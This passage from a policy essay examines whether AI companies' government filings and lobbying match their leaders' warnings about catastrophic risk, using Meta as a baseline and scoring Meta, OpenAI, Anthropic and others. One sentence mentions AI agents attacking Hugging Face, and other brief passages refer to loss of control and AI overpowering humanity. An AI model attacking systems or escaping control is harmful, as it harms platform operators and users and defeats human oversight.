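A worried company scores *o* + *i*₁ + *b*₁ and Meta scores *o* + *i*₂ + *b*₂. Subtracting Meta's score removes *o* and leaves (*i*₁ − *i*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂). This gives the observer *b*₁, as intended, only if the two companies have the same interests and the beliefs of Meta's leaders add nothing. The result understates the effect of the other company's fears if Meta's leaders are somewhat worried themselves, and overstates it if Meta has unusual commercial reasons to oppose rules.

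Both companies must also be replying to the same office, because *o* can be large. When NTIA asked about dangers in 2024, Meta wrote about hostile groups using open weights and about its tests of whether its models help with weapons. A year later the White House asked how to sustain American dominance. Published accounts of Meta's reply present China as a rival in the AI race and mention no weapons testing. Comparing OpenAI's reply to one office with Meta's reply to the other would mostly measure the difference between the offices.

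### An illustrative scoring

The scores below are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by a point.

| Score | Danger asserted by leaders | Rule requested for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They deny a catastrophe or attribute the fear to others | None, or only resistance to rules |
| 1 | They mention dangers of their own but name no catastrophe | Voluntary schemes or standards |
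| 2 | They name a catastrophe as a real possibility | A binding duty with conditions or a narrow scope |
| 3 | They name a catastrophe and give a probability or a near date | A binding duty that could delay or stop a model |

For March 2025, Meta gets 0 for its leaders' statements, as LeCun was still its best-known voice on risk, and 0 for its filing, in which it requested no duty on developers as far as published accounts show. OpenAI gets 2 for Altman's signature in 2023 and 1 for its voluntary testing scheme. Anthropic gets 3 for Amodei's forecast of large-scale destruction within one to three years, and 2 for saying that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks.

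For August 2026, Meta scores 2 for Zuckerberg's account of a system that outweighs everyone else and 1 for his offer to share unfinished models with the government. Anthropic's score for rules also rose that year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

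| Case | Danger | Rule | Gap | Gap minus Meta's in March 2025 | Gap minus Meta's in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Meta, August 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Compared with Meta's March 2025 score, OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings from that month each have an unexplained gap of one point. Compared with Meta's 2026 score, the same filings have no unexplained gap, and Anthropic's position in November 2026 has a smaller gap than Meta's.

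Meta's gap had already widened by a point in July 2025, four months after its White House filing. That month Zuckerberg wrote of unnamed "novel safety concerns", which would score 1, and Meta refused to sign the EU code, which would score 0. The 2026 score could also be worse for Meta, since Zuckerberg resisted fixed review periods in his letter. If a reader gave him 0 on rules for that, Meta's gap would be 2, wider than OpenAI's had been.

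The gap between the two scores is the same for OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2025, though Amodei had asserted more danger and his company had asked for more regulation, so it is safer to compare the scores separately. The 2026 scores for rules also come from essays, and a chief executive may promise more in an essay than the company's lawyers will put in a filing.

### How much a silent filing proves

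In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are run by people who privately fear a catastrophe. If 70% of the worried companies and 90% of the unworried ones would send the government a filing without safety language, the government would receive 160 such filings, 70 of them from worried companies. An observer who was 50% confident that a particular company's leaders were worried should lower that to 70/160, or about 44%, after reading such a filing from the company.

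A filing that contains safety language is much more informative than one without it. Thirty worried companies and ten unworried ones would send such a filing, so the observer's belief that the company is worried should rise to 75%.

The situation reverses when an office asks about danger directly, because silence is then stronger evidence than an answer. Suppose 10% of worried companies and 40% of unworried ones would avoid the subject. Silence would lower the observer's probability that a company is worried to 20%, while a full answer would raise it only to 60%. Meta's discussion of weapons in its reply to NTIA is the weaker kind of evidence.

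On the first set of figures, it would take nine independent silent filings to bring the observer's belief below 10%. Filings by the same policy staff under the same instructions are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

The 70% figure may be too low. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) studied the replies to the White House's 2025 request and found that safety advocacy was largely absent from the technology industry's replies, with Anthropic a notable exception. The replies studied included those from Google and OpenAI, whose leaders had signed the extinction statement. If 90% of worried companies would also stay silent, a silent filing would leave the observer's belief at exactly 50%.

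### Meta as a fair baseline

Meta's record from 2023 to 2026 has six episodes: LeCun's public arguments and Senate testimony, the NTIA filing, the fight over SB 1047, the White House consultation, the EU code and the letter of August 2026. Four positions on using Meta as a baseline can be tested against them, starting with the critics' position.

The White House consultation gives the critics their strongest support. Carvão and colleagues sorted the replies into six worldviews and grouped Meta, OpenAI and Amazon as "accelerationists", who want rapid development with little interference from regulators. If Altman's earlier fears had shaped OpenAI's filing, it should have differed more from Meta's. The critics also get some support from SB 1047, which Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed.

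The other four episodes help them less. LeCun left his strongest opinions out of his prepared testimony, so Meta's documents do not plainly show what an unworried company would write. Meta discussed misuse at length in its answers to NTIA, and a worried company would have had to go well beyond that to stand out. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code set it apart from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Microsoft and IBM also signed. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was describing loss of control himself, so the premise that Meta's leaders voice no catastrophic concern was no longer true.

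Meta also differs from the other labs more than the baseline argument allows. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a paper by Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, adds up federal lobbying spending since 2020. Meta had spent $90.9 million, the most of eight companies, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic. Most of Meta's lobbying concerned subjects other than AI. In 2024 it lobbied on 43 bills, of which 11 mentioned AI or a related term in their titles, while every bill that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on did. A company that lobbies mostly on other subjects has more relationships with officials to protect when it writes about AI.

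Fortune (2025) reported that when the White House deadline passed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had publicised their proposals and Meta had not. Those four companies were writing for newspapers as well as for officials.

Meta is useful as a baseline only for a fairly narrow comparison. In March 2025, it was a reasonable baseline for checking whether OpenAI and Google requested different rules on AI models than a company without their fears about AI, and their requests barely differed from Meta's.

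### One commercial interest behind words and filings

Meta's leaders play down the danger of AI, and its filings oppose limits on releasing models. These positions may agree because both protect Meta's strategy of giving models away. If so, their agreement is not evidence that the leaders are candid, and the filings show the effect of Meta's interest in open models, whatever its leaders believe.

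The first four episodes fit this account easily, because Meta or its people defended open release in each, and Zuckerberg explained the commercial motive in his 2024 essay.

The last two episodes test the account better, because Meta's business changed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason to publish less, and on the same day Meta told investors that competition was another reason. By the following summer the company was selling access to a closed model. As the account predicts, Meta's language about risk changed with its interests, and it continued to resist binding rules. But Zuckerberg also explained, unprompted, how a model might overpower humanity, which fits the account poorly because a company selling models has little to gain from saying so. LeCun's views fit poorly too, since he held them before Meta had an open-model business to defend and kept them after he left.

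The same suspicion can apply to the worried companies. The Indian Express pointed out that Anthropic was preparing for a public offering when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Alberto mentions an interpretation of the essay as marketing for the offering. Commercial interest can explain almost any statement if an observer chooses the interest afterwards. A fair test needs a case in which a company's interest conflicts with its leaders' fears. Amodei's proposed speed limits look like one because they would restrict Anthropic's own research, but they are ambiguous, since a limit that binds every lab could also preserve the lead of whichever lab is ahead.

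### An inconsistent record

A third objection is that Meta's statements disagree with each other, so the company cannot serve as an example of agreement. Its statements about danger did disagree in all six episodes, and the direction of the disagreement reversed.

Up to 2024, Meta expressed more concern about AI risk in its documents than LeCun, its most famous scientist, did in interviews and posts. His written testimony was milder than his interviews, and Sherman's letter on SB 1047 was milder than LeCun's posts about the bill. In 2025, Zuckerberg and the safety staff began to express more concern than the lobbyists, as the contrast between the Frontier AI Framework and the White House filing suggests. When Zuckerberg raised unspecified concerns that July and described loss of control in 2026, the accompanying requests did not bind Meta to anything.

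A defender of the baseline could argue that only Zuckerberg spoke for the company, since LeCun was a scientist. Counting only Zuckerberg would remove most of the disagreement before 2025, but the baseline would then depend on his statements about risk, which changed more than anyone else's at Meta.

Meta's record on rules is much steadier. Meta did not ask in any of the six episodes for a binding duty that would limit which models it could train or release. The critics' charge is mainly about rules, so this objection weakens their case less than it first appears to. The objection does mean that nobody can calculate a single gap for Meta and apply it from one year to the next.

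### Each company against itself

An observer could compare each company with its own past instead of with Meta. Differences in business model would then matter much less, because a company's interests usually change slowly.

Anthropic's record looks fairly coherent on this test, because its requests became stricter as Amodei came to see the danger as closer. In March 2025 it asked only for mandatory testing if evidence of critical risks appeared. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September he explained why he now favoured slowing down. He had thought it made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so companies could not have used the extra time well. He also wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's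 promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.

Altman's position has moved back and forth. He asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, OpenAI offered voluntary testing in 2025, and in September 2026 he said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That last promise concerned OpenAI's own conduct, so it did not require government action.

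This method's weakness is that the office and the times change along with the company. Between 2023 and 2026, one president ordered reporting on large models, another revoked the order, and AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In the illustrative scores, both Anthropic and Meta rose by one point on rules between March 2025 and late 2026. Since the less worried company rose as much as the worried one, the attack may explain the rise better than either leader's convictions. To separate the effect of events from the effect of convictions, an observer has to subtract other companies' changes from Anthropic's, so the method still needs comparison companies.

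Meta's six episodes also offer few points to compare. Only two centre on a formal reply to a general American consultation, and the two offices asked different questions. A company's record will also look steady if it has always warned of one thing and requested another.

### Other companies that could serve

IBM is the best check on the commercial explanation. It sells software and services to businesses, and like Meta it publishes model weights. IBM (2025) told the White House that "openness has always been a force for improving safety and security". According to Carvão and colleagues, it also argued that overly restrictive rules on open models would slow America down, and it preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits. IBM made much of the same case as Meta, though it has no social network and no equivalent of LeCun. An interest in open models therefore seems enough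 to produce such a filing. But IBM founded the AI Alliance with Meta, so the two companies' arguments may not be independent.

Hugging Face (2025) has an even stronger interest in openness, since it hosts more than 1.5 million public models. It told the White House that AI systems "remain first and foremost digital information systems", and that decades of experience in cybersecurity should guide their protection. It asked for documentation standards, public evaluation partnerships and computing power for open projects, and it mentioned neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The word "safety" occurs once in its filing, in the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Anthropic also used the word mostly in the names of institutes, so a word count would make the two filings look similar, though their contents are nearly opposite. Hugging Face is an imperfect comparator because strict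 rules for the largest models would fall mainly on the companies whose models it hosts.

Microsoft matches the big labs in size and answered the same notice. Its chief executive has said he isn't worried about human-level AI, and its filing, as Dinesh summarises it, argued for voluntary standards led by industry. It was also the most active lobbyist of Dinesh's eight companies, with 124 lobbying reports on AI-related bills in 2024 against Meta's 38. However, Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement, and the company has invested heavily in OpenAI, so it can't clearly be classed as worried or unworried.

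Jensen Huang of Nvidia is as relaxed in public about AI risk as any chief executive, but his company makes its money from chips. The rules that affect it most are export controls, which limit whom it may sell to. Nvidia isn't among the 16 large technology companies whose replies Carvão and colleagues examined, and Dinesh found that it lobbied on only one AI-related bill in 2024. Its lobbying spending rose 388% the next year, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Nvidia is much less useful for comparing what developers request than for comparing what executives say.

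Mistral is a useful comparison on the EU code because it trains models, publishes many of its weights and signed anyway. As a French company, it submits less to American agencies. Cohere (2025), a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, answered the White House and asked it to make AI adoption a "centerpiece" of the plan. Cohere is a better match than Nvidia because it trains its own models and has no social network to protect.

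Trade associations offer a different kind of baseline. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic belonged to TechNet. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that the group told the White House that existing law was often a better way to regulate the safe use of AI, and that any new rules should incorporate voluntary standards. Because an association has to satisfy members with different beliefs, its filing is a fair approximation of the position that their shared pressures produce. It probably leans toward weaker rules, since the members most hostile to rules can hold the others back.

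### Published analyses of company filings

Researchers have begun to analyze these documents in bulk, using methods that avoid some of the problems of relying on one company. None of the studies below was designed to compare a company's filings with its leaders' warnings.

Carvão and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign the sender of each of the 10,068 replies to the White House to a group and to label each reply with up to two of the six worldviews. They first compared its labels with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the labels matched for about 99% of the groups and 85% of the worldviews. After discarding 485 replies as frivolous, vague or off-topic, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from everyone else. They also read 45 replies closely themselves.

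The 85% agreement measures consistency, not accuracy, since two models can agree and both be wrong. The instructions may also have led the model to miss some concern about catastrophe. They assigned replies about America's lead over other countries to the national security label and listed "emerging threats" among that label's typical phrases. A company that described AI-made pathogens as a threat to the nation, as Anthropic did, could therefore be labeled national security instead of safety. In their own reading, the researchers placed Anthropic in both categories.

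*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments, selected from 13,698 submitted to 40 federal consultations on AI at ten agencies. Four of the researchers marked up a sample by hand and agreed on which passages counted as citations with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model then extracted the citations from every comment. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

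Every type of commenter cited its own work, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. For example, Meta relied in its NTIA filing on a paper that one of its vice-presidents had co-written. Counting citations avoids the problem of tone, because a lawyer can soften a sentence about danger without removing the source. But it can't show how worried a company is, since a company may cite a lot of research to argue for doing nothing.

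*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Dorst and colleagues, 2026) uses topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, to compare the subjects that academics, private individuals and companies raised in letters from the same White House consultation. The method can show that two companies both wrote about security, but not whether one wanted a rule and the other opposed it.

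*Unmitigated?* examined 539 public documents from 200 large listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk, using a language model to code the relevant passages and people to review every result. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment. Silence about misalignment is therefore normal even among these developers, which is another reason to read little into it. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power or the danger of racing, which Zuckerberg and Amodei put near the centre of their 2026 essays. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares weren't publicly traded, and it gathered most of its documents before that summer's incidents.

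Annual reports to American investors are another source. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) coded 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 reports of 20 companies chosen at random, the ten largest listed technology firms, and 20 companies that had just begun to mention AI as a risk. Shareholders can sue over a misleading account of a company's risks, which gives executives a reason to include dangers that a lobbyist would leave out. According to *Unmitigated?*, companies mostly discuss legal and competitive risks in these reports. Still, if a company told its investors about loss of control but left it out of its letters to officials, it would be hard to explain the omission by saying the company didn't believe in the risk.

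### A study that would do better than one company

With one unworried company and three worried ones, coincidence is a serious problem. If beliefs had no effect on filings and the four companies' requests were ranked by strictness, Meta would still come last one time in four. With nine unworried companies and three worried ones, the three would take the top three places by luck only once in 220 times. A better study therefore needs more companies before it needs cleverer scoring:

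1. Choose about twelve companies that train or publish large models, including several that release weights and several that don't, in both the worried and the unworried groups if possible.
2. Collect their replies to the same consultations over several years. Include offices that asked about danger, where silence is informative, and offices that didn't, where a voluntary warning is.
3. Have one team score leaders' statements and a second team score filings with the company names removed, using a written scale and reporting how often the scorers agree.
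4. Score each filing on an unrelated subject too, such as copyright or permits for power plants.
5. Add the companies' annual reports, their lobbying disclosures and a measure of conduct.

The fourth step is to check whether the worried companies also ask for stricter rules on copyright. If they do, they may simply be friendlier to regulation, and their fears about AI explain less than they seemed to. To score the companies' conduct, the researchers could adapt the rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which includes whether a company publishes its tests for severe risks.

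A language model could help with the scoring, but the researchers should fix and publish the criteria first. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that commercial models' results vary with the prompt and the model, and that any scoring system contains value judgements its designers should state. The scale above makes one by treating a binding rule as the natural response to a serious danger. LeCun would object that a bad rule could make AI less safe by concentrating it in a few companies.

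The analysis could use a standard statistical model for repeated observations of the same companies:

*R* = company + consultation + *β* × *D* + *γ* × *O* + error

Here *R* is the strictness of the rule that a company requests in one filing, *D* is how much danger its leaders were asserting at the time, and *O* is how much the company then depended on releasing open models. The company term absorbs permanent differences between companies, such as Meta's social networks, and the consultation term absorbs the office and the politics at the time. A *β* near zero would support the critics, and a clearly positive one would mean that companies ask for stricter rules when their leaders voice more fear.

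Because the company term accounts for permanent differences between companies, the estimate of *β* depends on leaders who changed their minds. Few have, though Zuckerberg and Altman are two examples. The analysis would also miss anything said by telephone, such as the calls that delayed the executive order on vetting models in May 2026. Lobbying disclosures name the bills a company worked on but generally omit what its lobbyists wanted, so a company could request strict rules in writing, oppose them in private and still score well.
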